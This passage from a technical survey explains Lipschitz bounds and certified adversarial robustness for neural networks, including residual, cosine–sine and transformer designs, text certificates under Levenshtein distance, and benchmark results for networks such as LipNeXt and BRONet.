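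Kuang and colleagues argue that large networks have many opportunities of the second kind, because very different weights can produce almost the same function. They cite Leino and colleagues, who found incidentally that their product bound became tight when training penalized it. They also prove that minimizing the product bound brings it down to the true Lipschitz constant in a purely linear network that has to return its input unchanged.

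Lipschitz-margin training also tightened the product bound on Tsuzuku and colleagues' small MNIST network, from about 40 times the estimated global constant to 1.42 times. LipSDP and ECLipsE tighten a bound without changing the network, but ECLipsE improved the bound on Kuang and colleagues' network by a factor of only 1.5, far less than 40.

The improvement depends on the penalty being part of training. A standard network downloaded from elsewhere gains nothing from it without retraining.

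### Linear residual blocks

An ordinary residual block computes x + g(x), where the branch g contains several layers and activations. If g has a Lipschitz bound K, the usual bound for the block is 1 + K. This bound is exact only if the change in g(x) can point in the same direction as the change in x when g stretches that change the most. Hu, Zou and colleagues consider this unlikely, because random vectors in high-dimensional spaces are almost perpendicular.

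Suppose g rotates every vector in the plane by 90 degrees. Then K = 1 and the formula gives a bound of 2, but x and g(x) are perpendicular, so their sum is only √2 times as long as x. For ten such blocks in a row, the product bound is 1,024 and the true constant is 32.

LiResNet removes the activations from the branch, which leaves

x + Conv(x).

This is itself a single convolution. Its kernel is the branch's kernel with 1 added to the central weight that connects each channel to itself. Power iteration can then estimate the norm of the whole block, so there is no need to bound it by 1 plus the norm of the branch. In the rotation example, the estimate would be √2 for each block, and the product for ten blocks would be exactly 32. MaxMin activations between the blocks make the network nonlinear.

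A single convolution can compute anything a linear block can, but the block is easier to train because the direct path for x helps gradients reach the early layers. On CIFAR-100, Hu, Zou and colleagues found that certified accuracy improved with depth for LiResNet but not for three orthogonal designs (BCOP, SOC and Cayley layers). The comparison doesn't show that the tighter bound caused this difference, because the networks also differed in how they kept their norms small.

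The block makes each factor in the product more accurate, but the directions that successive blocks stretch most can still be misaligned.

### Cosine–sine networks

Kuang and colleagues defend the product bound. They argue that most research has kept ReLU-like activations and looked for better bounds, when one could choose an activation for which the product bound works well. Their activation replaces each hidden value v with the pair (cos v, sin v). The squares of the slopes, −sin v and cos v, add up to 1, so a small change in v moves the pair by the same distance whatever the value of v, and no neuron can become inactive.

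The pair also makes biases unnecessary, since

w · sin(x + b) = (w · sin b) · cos x + (w · cos b) · sin x.

For example, sin x + sin(x + π) is always 0. A network that computes it with two sine units, one with a bias of π, has two input weights and two output weights, all equal to 1, so its product bound is 2. Writing the same function as a weighted sum of cos x and sin x makes both output weights 0, so the bound is also 0.

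A layer of the network computes

A · Λ cos(Λ⁻¹x) + B · Λ sin(Λ⁻¹x),

where A and B are weight matrices and Λ is a diagonal matrix of learned positive scales. A scale changes how quickly a neuron oscillates but not its steepest slope, so it does not appear in the bound. The bound for the whole network is the norm of the first weight matrix multiplied, for each layer, by the norm of A and B placed side by side.

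To keep the bound near a target L*, training minimizes the loss plus μ times the bound. Every 200 steps, it multiplies μ by the current bound divided by L*, so μ grows when the bound is above the target and shrinks when it is below. The bound moves back and forth across the target, so the network satisfies the constraint at only some points during training.

Kuang and colleagues trained MNIST classifiers for ten targets between 10 and 100. They compared their method with AOL and with three other designs that satisfy the bound by construction. Sandwich layers build LipSDP's condition into the weights. Convex potential layers (CPL) are residual blocks of the form x − τWᵀReLU(Wx + b) with the largest permitted τ. SLL generalizes CPL by scaling each neuron separately. Kuang and colleagues also trained an ordinary ReLU network with the same penalty. The table shows the average training loss for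 five of the targets. It omits AOL and SLL, which never had the lowest loss.

| Target | Sandwich | CPL | ReLU with penalty | Cosine–sine with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.3 × 10⁻³ | 5.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 16.7 | 4.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 21.5 | 9.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 46.4 | 8.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
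| 100 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 8.4 × 10⁻⁹ |

The cosine–sine network had the lowest loss at the seven largest targets, and CPL had the lowest at the three smallest. At a target of 100, even the ReLU network with the penalty had a lower loss than Sandwich, so the training method accounts for part of the improvement. At a target of 10, the ReLU network's loss was six times that of the cosine–sine network, so the activation matters more when the constraint is strict.

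These results are weak evidence about robustness. Test accuracy was between 98.05% and 98.79% for every method and target, and Kuang and colleagues did not measure certified accuracy. The differences in loss also amount to small differences in certified radius. For two classes, a loss this small is about e^(−M), where M is the margin, so at a target of 100, the 2.5-fold advantage over Sandwich corresponds to about 0.9 more margin, or 0.006 more certified radius. Kuang and colleagues also left out MaxMin, the usual choice for certified classifiers, and FullSort, because both took too long to train.

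A second test does include MaxMin and FullSort. It uses autoencoders, which compress an image to a few numbers and reconstruct it. With a Lipschitz bound of 1, the cosine–sine network had the lowest reconstruction error at all five sizes. Its error was 12% to 24% below that of principal component analysis, the best linear method, while the other networks did about as well as the linear method or worse. But each network learned its own distance measure, and the bound of 1 holds only for that measure. The bound can be much larger in Euclidean distance, so this test doesn't show that the networks would give good Euclidean certificates.

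Kuang and colleagues also searched for pairs of inputs that the autoencoders stretch as much as possible. For the cosine–sine networks, the largest stretch found was between 0.52 and 0.76, so the bounds were too large by a factor of at most 1.9. For the ReLU networks with the penalty, it was between 0.25 and 0.51, so the bounds could be too large by a factor of up to 4. However, the search seems to fall well short of the true maximum. The MaxMin networks used orthogonalized weights in shapes for which the true constant should be almost exactly 1, yet the search found only 0.19 to 0.53. The ReLU bounds may therefore be much tighter than these figures suggest.

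### Corners in the decision boundary

Even the exact Lipschitz constant does not always give exact certificates. Networks with ReLU, MaxMin or other sorting activations are piecewise linear, and Leino proved that this limits how well a Lipschitz bound can certify them.

A two-class MaxMin network with two hidden neurons can compute the score difference max(x₁, x₂), which has a Lipschitz constant of 1. Its decision boundary has a right-angled corner at the origin. At the point (0.4, 0.4), the score difference is 0.4, so the certified radius is 0.4. But the nearest boundary point is the corner, which is 0.57 away, so the point is robust at a radius of 0.5 but not certified. Beyond the corner, the inputs exactly 0.5 from the boundary form a quarter circle, while those with a certified radius of exactly 0.5 form another right angle.

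Leino calls a certification method complete for a class of networks if every decision boundary the class can produce belongs to some network in the class on which the method certifies exactly the robust inputs. Leino proved that a method is incomplete for piecewise linear networks if the edge of its certified region is always piecewise linear for such networks. This is true of certification with a global Lipschitz bound, because the edge lies where the margin, which is piecewise linear, equals a fixed number. The result concerns Euclidean distance and holds even when the exact Lipschitz constant is known, so calculating the constant more accurately cannot avoid it. Leino also proved that exact local constants are not enough for completeness.

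Certification with a global bound is complete if the scores can be any Lipschitz functions, because scores based on the distance to the decision boundary give exact certificates. The obstacle to a tight bound is therefore piecewise linearity rather than the use of a global bound.

The theorem doesn't rule out good certificates for piecewise linear networks. A network with more pieces can approximate the quarter circle arbitrarily closely, and certified accuracy depends only on the data points, not on every point near a corner. Leino tested this with two-dimensional data placed around such a corner at a distance of 0.5. A network with two hidden neurons can have a boundary that is robust at every data point, but it cannot certify all of them. A trained network with 20 hidden neurons certified more of the points, and one with 200 certified nearly all of them.

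The problem could be worse in higher dimensions. Suppose d perpendicular flat pieces of the decision boundary meet at a corner, and consider the cube of side ε just beyond it. If the network's score surfaces run parallel to the boundary, none of the cube can be certified at radius ε. For d = 2, about 79% of the cube is within ε of the corner, so the other 21% is robust but uncertified. For d = 10, 0.25% is that close, so 99.75% is robust but uncertified. These are shares of volume, though, and nobody has shown that images often lie in such regions.

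When the network was too small, training tended to make the corner blunter, which leaves fewer points uncertified but can misclassify others. Too small a network can therefore lower clean accuracy instead of loosening the certificates. Extra neurons may not fully solve the problem, because training encourages rounding of the score surfaces only near training images, and a test image near another corner may remain uncertified.

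Leino recommends developing smooth activations that also preserve gradient length. Cosine–sine networks are smooth, so the theorem does not apply to them, but Kuang and colleagues did not test whether these networks certify more inputs near corners.

### Which looseness can training remove?

Training to keep the product bound small can remove looseness that isn't needed to represent the function. Badly scaled neurons, layers that undo each other's stretching, and large weights on neurons that are always inactive all raise the bound without lowering the classification loss, so a penalty on the bound discourages them.

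Training cannot remove looseness that is present for every choice of weights in a given design. For example, |x| has Lipschitz constant 1, but a ReLU network with one hidden layer needs a product bound of at least 2 to compute it. Removing this kind of looseness requires a different design, such as MaxMin for |x| or linear blocks in place of the "1 + K" formula. A penalized ReLU network may instead learn a flatter function, and its bound then looks tight because the network no longer computes the functions for which the bound would be loose.

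Corners remain a problem even when the bound equals the true constant. In Tsuzuku and colleagues' MNIST network, successful attacks after training were still 1.15 times as large as the estimated local constant implied. Part of this gap could come from corners, from slopes that flatten on the way to the boundary, or from attacks that missed the nearest adversarial example.

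## Can transformers be given useful Lipschitz bounds?

Transformers are the networks behind today's language models and many image classifiers. A standard transformer has no global Lipschitz constant because its attention layers can amplify a small change in their input by an arbitrarily large factor. Researchers have built versions with finite bounds. These bounds help keep training stable but have contributed little to certification so far. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

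### Why attention has no Lipschitz constant

A transformer splits its input into tokens, such as word fragments or image patches, and represents each as a vector. An attention layer multiplies each vector by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The score of token j for token i is the dot product of i's query and j's key, divided by the square root of their dimension. Softmax turns the scores for token i into weights that add up to 1, and the output for token i is the weighted average of all the values.

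Unlike a linear layer, whose weights are fixed, attention multiplies its input by weights that depend on that input. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that the derivative of this product is unbounded.

Suppose that each token is a single number, its value is the number itself, and the score of token j for token i is xᵢxⱼ. For the tokens 0, 10 and −10, all scores for the first token are 0, so each weight is 1/3 and the output is 0. If the first token changes to 0.1, the scores become 0.01, 1 and −1, and the weights become about 0.25, 0.66 and 0.09. The output is then 5.76, so it has moved almost 58 times as far as the input.

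When the first of N tokens is 0, the slope of its output is 1/N plus the variance of the tokens. Here that is 1/3 + 66.7 = 67. If the other two tokens were at 100 and −100, the slope would be 6,667, and it grows without limit as they move further apart. Kim and colleagues showed that the slope remains unbounded even when offsets are added to the queries and keys.

Attention does have a finite Lipschitz constant if its inputs are bounded, as pixel values are. But this constant depends on the range of the inputs and can be huge, as the example shows. The range also differs from layer to layer because it depends on the weights of all earlier layers. Kim and colleagues suggested squeezing each layer's input into a fixed range with a sigmoid, but warned that gradients could vanish where the sigmoid is flat.

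### Layer normalization

Most transformers also use layer normalization, which subtracts the mean of a token's entries and divides by their standard deviation. It turns (0.001, −0.001) into (1, −1) and (−0.001, 0.001) into (−1, 1), making the distance between them 1,000 times larger. This factor grows without limit as the standard deviation approaches zero.

Practical versions of layer normalization add a small number ε to the variance before taking its square root. This makes the layer Lipschitz, with a Euclidean constant of 1/√ε if the learned scales are all 1. For ε = 10⁻⁵ the constant is about 316, so 24 such layers in sequence would contribute a factor of about 10⁶⁰ to the product bound.

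### Distance-based attention

Kim and colleagues replaced the dot product with the negative squared distance between query and key. In the example with tokens 0, 10 and −10, the first token's scores become 0, −100 and −100, so almost all the weight is on the token itself and the slope is close to 1. Distant tokens can no longer cause a steep slope because their weights are tiny.

This works only if queries and keys use the same weight matrix. Otherwise, a token's query can be far from its own key and halfway between the keys of two distant tokens, so a small change in the query shifts most of the attention weight from one to the other.

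The resulting bound depends on the norms of the weight matrices and the number of tokens N, but not on the size of the inputs. It grows roughly as log N in the maximum norm and √N · log N in the Euclidean norm. For one 64-dimensional attention head (one set of queries, keys and values) with weight norms of 1, the Euclidean bound is about 10 for 64 tokens and 75 for 1,024.

Kim and colleagues trained character-level language models with a fixed learning rate. Dot-product attention failed to train with more than 10 layers, while distance-based attention trained with 18, the most that fitted on their GPU. Their best test losses were similar, at 1.017 for dot-product attention and 1.008 for distance-based attention. Dividing each distance-based attention layer by its Lipschitz bound gave a loss of 1.246 with two layers, compared with 1.061 for dot-product attention. With 16 layers, the loss fell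 to 1.029. Kim and colleagues wanted invertible networks and did not calculate robustness certificates.

Brau and colleagues mention another option, which is to keep the dot product and rescale the scores during training. Dividing the scores in the example by 100 reduces the slope from 67 to 1. But a fixed divisor fails for larger inputs, so the divisor has to depend on the input, and any bound has to account for that dependence.

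### LipsFormer

Qi, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *LipsFormer*, replaced every component of a vision transformer that lacks a Lipschitz constant:

- **CenterNorm** replaces layer normalization. It subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. For D entries, it multiplies the result by D/(D − 1), which is also its Lipschitz constant at the start of training.
- **Scaled cosine attention** divides each query, key and value by its length before computing the scores.
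- **Weighted residual connections** compute x + αf(x), where α is learned and starts at a small value such as 0.2.
- **Spectral initialization** divides each weight matrix by its spectral norm once, before training.

To avoid dividing by zero, cosine attention adds ε to the squared length before taking the square root, so a factor of 1/√ε appears in its bound too. The Euclidean bound for one head is

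(2ν/√ε) · (N(N − 1)τ‖W_K‖₂ + (N − 1)τ‖W_Q‖₂ + N‖W_V‖₂),

where τ scales the scores, ν scales the output, and W_K, W_Q and W_V produce the keys, queries and values. With 128 tokens, τ = 12, ν = 1, ε = 10⁻⁶ and weight norms of 1, this is about 390 million for a single layer.

If α is 1 divided by the number of residual blocks, the bound for the whole network is at most exp(κ), where κ is the largest bound of any block. For κ = 1 that is about 2.7 at any depth, but for κ in the hundreds of millions it is useless. The weights can also grow after initialization. Qi and colleagues note that one could limit the learned scales throughout training, but their guarantee holds only at initialization.

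Qi and colleagues designed LipsFormer to make training stable, and they succeeded. A small LipsFormer reached 83.5% accuracy on ImageNet without a warm-up phase of low learning rates, compared with 82.7% for the transformer it was based on. In shorter runs, restoring layer normalization prevented convergence, and restoring dot-product attention made training diverge. They did not measure certified accuracy.

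### Muon and spectral capping

In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) limited the weight norms throughout training. They used Muon, an optimizer that sets all the singular values of each update to about 1 and then multiplies the update by the learning rate η. The spectral norm of an update is therefore at most η, provided Muon's approximation never produces singular values above 1. If a matrix has a norm of at most σ_max before the update, its norm afterwards is at most σ_max + η, so the largest correction needed is known in advance. AdamW, the usual optimizer for transformers, gives no such limit.

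With Muon, even ordinary weight decay puts a hard limit on the weight norm. Each step multiplies the weights by 1 − λη and adds an update of norm at most η. A norm of 1/λ cannot grow, because the decay removes as much as the update can add.

Spectral capping is a fast approximation to clipping the singular values. Newhouse and colleagues use odd polynomials of the weight matrix, which, like the Parseval update, change the singular values but not the singular directions. Their "soft cap" applies two polynomials in turn:

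σ → σ − ασ³, then σ → σ + ασ³.

The program computes the smallest α that brings σ_max + η back to σ_max. For σ_max = 1 and η = 0.1, α is about 0.159. The soft cap reduces 1.1 to 1 but 0.5 only to 0.498. A hard cap approximates exact clipping more closely, but its errors can build up late in training, when the learning rate approaches zero.

### Calculating the bound

Newhouse and colleagues removed layer normalization and kept dot-product attention, but divided the scores by the dimension d instead of √d. They measured each token's vector by its root-mean-square (RMS) size, which is its Euclidean length divided by √d, and took the largest value over all tokens. In this norm, attention has a bound of

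max(1, ‖v‖ · max(‖q‖, ‖k‖))

with respect to its queries q, keys k and values v. This is 1 if none of them has a size above 1. They also replaced each residual connection with a weighted average of x and the block's output. With 24 connections, the block's output has a weight of 1/24.

The attention bound depends on the size of the activations (the values inside the network), so the program first finds an upper limit on their size, layer by layer, starting from token vectors of size at most 1. It then uses these limits to bound the slopes.

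If every weight matrix has a norm of at most 1, the activations never exceed size 1 and the Lipschitz bound stays small. If the norms can reach 16, an ordinary two-matrix block can enlarge its input by a factor of 16 × 16/1.13 ≈ 227 (the 1.13 comes from a rescaled activation function). The block's output is then averaged with its input, at weights of 1/24 and 23/24, but the limit on the activations still grows about tenfold, since (23 + 227)/24 ≈ 10.4. The attention bound grows with the square of that limit, so it quickly becomes astronomical.

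### Accuracy and the size of the bound

Newhouse and colleagues trained models with 145 million parameters to predict the next token of internet text.

| Model | Limit on weight norms | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy (%) | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned baseline | None | None | 39.4 | 148,480 |
| Spectral normalization | 1 | 10 | 21.2 | 14 |
| Hard cap | 8 | 10¹⁰⁵ | 34.8 | 71 |
| Soft cap | 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5 | 292 |
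| Spectral normalization | 8 | 10¹³⁴ | 36.2 | 103 |
| LipsFormer | None | 10¹³⁰ | 30.1 | 61 |
| Spectral normalization, four times the training text | 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5 | 160 |

The model with a bound of 10 was right about half as often as the baseline. Matching the baseline took a bound of 10²⁶⁴ and four times as much training text. Both of these models used spectral normalization, so their results are not evidence for capping. At a limit of 8, however, the soft cap gave slightly higher accuracy and a much smaller bound than normalization.

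Two of the bounds need caution. Newhouse and colleagues estimated the norms for spectral normalization with two rounds of power iteration, but the actual norms exceeded the limit by about 10%. A certificate would therefore have to use measured norms. For LipsFormer, they used the head dimension, 128, instead of the number of tokens, which the theorem requires, so the bound is too small if the sequences were longer than 128 tokens.

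Small bounds hurt performance less on an easier task. A transformer with about 2 million parameters and a Lipschitz bound below 2 predicted the next character of Shakespeare's plays with 60% accuracy. Its loss was 1.29, compared with 1.47 for a published baseline, although the baseline used a different optimizer and may not have been well tuned.

Even a bound of 10 would give weak certificates for next-token predictions, because the RMS norm averages over all the scores. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, an RMS change of 1 allows a single score to change by √50,000 ≈ 224.

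### What the small activations suggest

In the model with a bound of 10²⁶⁴, the largest activation on a batch of 393,000 tokens was 160. The worst case assumed in the calculation allows activations many orders of magnitude larger than those real text produced, which suggests that the bound is extremely loose.

Small activations do not show that the model is robust, because an activation's size doesn't measure how fast it changes with the input. The function sin(1,000x) never exceeds 1, but its slope reaches 1,000. Ordinary text may also not include the inputs to which the model is most sensitive. A Lipschitz bound of 10²⁶⁴ can't provide a useful robustness certificate either, even if the true constant is much smaller, because a margin of 10 would give a certified radius of less than 10⁻²⁶².

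Newhouse and colleagues tested small fully connected CIFAR-10 classifiers, but not their transformers, for robustness to adversarial attacks. Of two classifiers with about 45% clean accuracy, the one with a Lipschitz bound of 15.2 kept more of its accuracy under attack than the one with a bound of 7,618.8. The benefit they showed for transformers was stable training. Transformers with weight limits trained without layer normalization or the other usual stabilizers, while the same architecture without the limits diverged.

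### Certificates for images

Hu and colleagues avoided the problem in LipNeXt by leaving attention out. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) cites two attempts to certify transformers: LipShiFT, a "shift-based" vision transformer from 2025, and *Certifiably Robust Transformers with 1-Lipschitz Self-Attention*.

*Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026) keeps standard attention and gets its guarantee from random noise. The noise limits how much a small change to the image can affect the distribution of outputs, so only the layers before the noise need a sensitivity bound. Adding the noise right after the first layer, which turns image patches into vectors, worked as the theory predicts. Adding it after an attention block produced no certified robustness, because the network learned during training to cancel the noise's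 effect.

### Certificates for text

Text certificates need a different distance, because text changes by whole characters rather than by small numerical amounts. The Levenshtein distance between two texts is the smallest number of character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, derived Lipschitz bounds for this distance. Their method, LipsLev, covers convolutional text classifiers, not transformers.

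Inside the network, a text is a sequence of vectors, so the method uses a distance that also works for such sequences. It aligns the two sequences to minimize the sum of the distances between matched vectors and the norms of unmatched ones. One edit to the text changes the input sequence by at most the largest norm of a character vector or the largest distance between two character vectors, whichever is greater. A convolution multiplies this change by at most the sum of the norms of its weight matrices, one for each position in the kernel. Multiplying the bound on the input change by the factor for each convolution and by the norm of the difference between two classes' output weights gives a bound G on how much one edit can change the gap between their scores. If the gap is 2.5 and G = 1, two edits can reduce it by at most 2, so they can't close it.

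LipsLev certifies an input with a single run of the network, whereas an earlier method for character replacements could need tens of thousands. On AG-News, a benchmark of news articles in four categories, LipsLev certified that 38.80% of the articles would be classified correctly after any one edit, and 13.93% after any two. These figures are low. The four categories are equally common, so a classifier that always gives the same answer would score 25% at any number of edits.

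Earlier verifiers cover transformers, but only against attacks that replace words with listed synonyms and so leave the length of the text unchanged. Abad Rocamora and colleagues believe LipsLev can extend to more complex models. For a transformer, this would require bounding how much one inserted character can change the output of attention, where every token affects every other.

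## What certified accuracy do these networks reach?

LipNeXt, from January 2026, has most of the best published scores for 1-Lipschitz image classifiers. The October 2026 tutorial by Brau and colleagues discusses no newer classifier. Without extra training data, LipNeXt classifies 85.0% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly and certifies 73.2% at a radius of 36/255, up from 58.4% for the first GloRo Nets in 2021.

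The table shows clean accuracy and certified accuracy at three Euclidean radii, in per cent. The LipNeXt and AOL figures are from Hu and colleagues. The BRONet figures are from *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025). "Generated images" means the training set included artificial pictures, and a dash means no score is listed.

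| Dataset | Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean | 36/255 | 108/255 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | AOL | 136 million | No | 71.6 | 64.0 | 49.0 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 68 million | No | 81.6 | 70.6 | 42.5 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 64 million | No | 81.5 | 71.2 | 45.9 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 256 million | No | 85.0 | 73.2 | 43.3 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 512 million | Yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 55.8 | – |
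| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 256 million | No | 57.4 | 44.1 | 22.2 | – |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 512 million | Yes | 63.6 | 55.2 | 28.3 | – |
| Tiny-ImageNet | LipNeXt | 256 million | No | 45.5 | 35.0 | 18.0 | – |
| ImageNet | BRONet | 86 million | Yes | 52.3 | 40.7 | 21.6 | – |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 57.0 | 41.2 | – | – |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt, trained for radius 1 | 2 billion | No | 41.0 | – | – | 22.4 |

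### The radius changes the ranking

Among the CIFAR-10 networks trained without generated images, AOL has the lowest certified accuracy at radius 36/255 and the highest at 108/255. Its clean accuracy is about 10 points below that of the smaller LipNeXt. Training losses can raise certified accuracy at large radii while lowering clean accuracy, so AOL's lead at 108/255 may come from how its designers trained it rather than from the layer.

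AOL's lead over SLL depends on which paper's figures are used. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (Hu, Leino and colleagues, 2023) lists 51.3% at 108/255 for the largest SLL network, which would put it ahead of AOL, but the LipNeXt and BRONet papers both list 47.1%.

The last two rows of the table describe different networks. Hu and colleagues trained one for each radius, so no single LipNeXt network has both 57.0% clean accuracy and 22.4% certified accuracy at radius 1.

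A fixed Euclidean radius also means something different on larger images. A radius of 36/255 allows an even shift of about 0.65 of a colour step on CIFAR-10, but only 0.09 at 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for ImageNet. There it takes a radius of 1 to allow 0.66. For changes spread over the whole picture, the ImageNet counterpart of 73.2% on CIFAR-10 is therefore closer to 22.4% than to 41.2%. (For a change to a single pixel, the image size makes no difference.)

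### Comparing layers on equal terms

A new network usually comes with its own architecture, loss and training schedule, so it is hard to tell from its score how much any one component contributed. In 2024 Prach and colleagues compared seven 1-Lipschitz layers using the same convolutional architecture, loss and optimizer. They gave every network the same training time on one A100 GPU (2, 10 or 24 hours), so slower layers made fewer passes through the data. The networks came in four sizes, from about 1.5 to 100 million parameters. For each combination of layer, size and dataset, they used 16 trial runs to choose the learning rate and weight decay.

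The table shows each layer's best certified accuracy at 36/255, across all sizes, after 24 hours. Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet with larger images than the other three datasets. The last two columns compare each layer with a standard convolution.

| Layer | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Imagenette | Training time per pass | Work per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
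| SOC | 66.3 | 34.9 | 21.2 | 78.4 | About 3 times | Several convolutions |
| CPL | 65.2 | 33.2 | 20.3 | 82.4 | Slightly longer | Two convolutions |
| LOT | 64.6 | 32.5 | 21.9 | – | Much longer | Fourier transforms |
| SLL | 62.8 | 30.5 | 18.8 | 78.0 | Longer in large networks | Two convolutions |
| AOL | 61.5 | 31.4 | 21.0 | 79.9 | Longer in large networks | The same |
| BCOP | 61.5 | 31.2 | 17.2 | 80.1 | Much longer | The same |
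| Cayley | 61.1 | 30.5 | 19.5 | 75.8 | Much longer | Fourier transforms |

No layer performed best in every setting. SOC and LOT did well even though they are slow, so the number of passes over the training data was not decisive. The second-largest networks usually did best because the largest ones got through less data in 24 hours of training.

Memory was a harder limit, because in LOT and Cayley layers the memory for computing the weights grows with the number of pixels times the square of the number of channels. Prach and colleagues recommended CPL overall because it came close to SOC with less time and memory. They suggested AOL or BCOP when predictions have to be fast.

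Later networks have exceeded all of these scores. On CIFAR-100, the best layer in the comparison reached 34.9% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255, while LipNeXt reaches 44.1% without using generated images.

The choice of layer also seems to matter less in newer systems. Lai and colleagues trained LiResNet networks with their own loss and generated images, varying only the convolutions in the main part of the network. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at 36/255 ranged from 76.4% with LOT to 78.3% with BRO, their own orthogonal layer. SOC (78.2%) and Cayley (77.7%) differed by 0.5 points, compared with 5.2 in the earlier comparison. LOT may have come last because memory limits allowed only 2 of its layers, while BRO and SOC had 12.

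On ImageNet, Lai and colleagues added their changes to LiResNet one at a time. The new loss raised certified accuracy at 36/255 the most, from 35.3% to 36.6%. A different pooling step then raised it to 37.1%, and the BRO layers raised it to 37.6%.

### Larger networks

For years, adding parameters did little to raise certified accuracy. Hu, Leino and colleagues report that enlarging LiResNet helped less and less beyond about a dozen blocks with 512 channels, and that at that size it still could not overfit the CIFAR-10 training set.

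Hu and colleagues tested whether LipNeXt keeps improving with size. They trained networks of different widths and depths on 400 randomly chosen ImageNet classes and measured certified accuracy at radius 1. With 32 layers, accuracy rose from 22.9% at a width of 1,024 channels to 26.2% at 2,048 and 30.0% at 4,096. Each doubling of the width quadruples the number of parameters, and the second doubling raised accuracy slightly more than the first.

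Depth helped less than width. At a width of 2,048, going from 8 to 32 layers raised certified accuracy from 22.4% to 26.2%, but going to 128 layers added only 0.6 points. Hu and colleagues also compared five shapes with about one billion parameters each and found 32 layers best, at 30.0%, with the others between 28.6% and 29.6%. This ranking is doubtful because the network with 128 layers and 2,048 channels appears in both experiments, with a certified accuracy of 26.8% in one and 28.9% in the other. Hu and colleagues do not explain this 2.1-point difference, which is larger than the whole spread among the five shapes. The effect of width, 7.1 points from the narrowest network to the widest, is much more reliable.

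On all 1,000 classes, enlarging LipNeXt from one to two billion parameters raised its certified accuracy from 40.3% to 41.2% at radius 36/255 and from 21.1% to 22.4% at radius 1. Hu and colleagues report leads over earlier work of 3 points at the smaller radius and 8 at the larger. The 8-point lead is over a LiResNet with 51 million parameters, about a fortieth of LipNeXt's size. The 3-point lead is over BRONet trained without generated images. With those images, BRONet trails LipNeXt by 0.5 points and has less than a twentieth of its parameters.

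Enlarging a network can also reduce certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10 without generated images, going from 64 to 256 million parameters raised LipNeXt's clean accuracy by 3.5 points and its certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255 by 2.0. But certified accuracy fell by 0.4 points at 72/255 and by 2.6 at 108/255. Hu and colleagues report that clean accuracy kept rising and certified accuracy kept falling as they enlarged the network further. They attribute this to robust overfitting, in which a network's robustness on its training images does not carry over to new ones. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, going from 64 to 256 million parameters raised certified accuracy at all three radii.

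### Generated images

More training images can reduce overfitting, and diffusion models can produce them in large numbers. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into images resembling its training data. Hu, Leino and colleagues trained one on each benchmark's own training set and used it to generate images for each class. A separate classifier then estimated how well each image matched its class, and they discarded the lowest-scoring 20%. That classifier had been trained on 940 million outside images before being adapted to the benchmark, so the filtering brings some outside information into the training set.

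Lai and colleagues trained LiResNet with and without such images, which gives a fairly direct measure of the images' value. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | Generated images added | Clean | 36/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 81.0 | 69.8 | 42.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 million | 87.0 | 78.1 | 53.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | None | 53.0 | 40.2 | 19.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1 million | 61.0 | 48.4 | 26.5 |
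| ImageNet | None | 47.3 | 35.3 | 16.9 |
| ImageNet | 2 million | 50.9 | 38.4 | 18.9 |

On CIFAR-10, the gain of 8.3 points at 36/255 is more than four times the spread between the best and worst layers in Lai and colleagues' comparison. Some of this gain may come from extra computation, because each training step used 768 generated images on top of the usual 256 real ones. The smaller gain on ImageNet is unsurprising, since ImageNet already has over a million training images, compared with CIFAR-10's 50,000, and 2 million more is a modest addition.

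Generated images help much less than real ones, however. Prach and Lampert measured an improvement of five points each time the number of real training images doubled. Adding four million generated images to the CIFAR-10 training set doubles its size more than six times, but improved results by less than ten points.

Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models*, found that adding diffusion-generated training images raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by up to 5.28 points across four architectures. Networks with the largest gap between training and test accuracy gained the most. The generated images nearly closed this gap, and 1 million did so about as well as 10 million. These findings fit the view that a lack of data, rather than the rigidity of the networks, limits certified accuracy on CIFAR-10.

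When LipNeXt is trained with generated images, enlarging it no longer lowers its certified accuracy. Going from 256 to 512 million parameters raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 79.2% to 81.7% at a radius of 36/255 and from 54.9% to 55.8% at 108/255.

Brau and colleagues doubt that this approach can scale indefinitely. They point to adversarial training, where the best CIFAR-10 network used 300 million generated images to reach 74% accuracy under attack. The scaling law fitted in that work levels off at about 90% accuracy, and closing the gap would take around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, compared with just over 10²¹ for the existing network.

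### Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack

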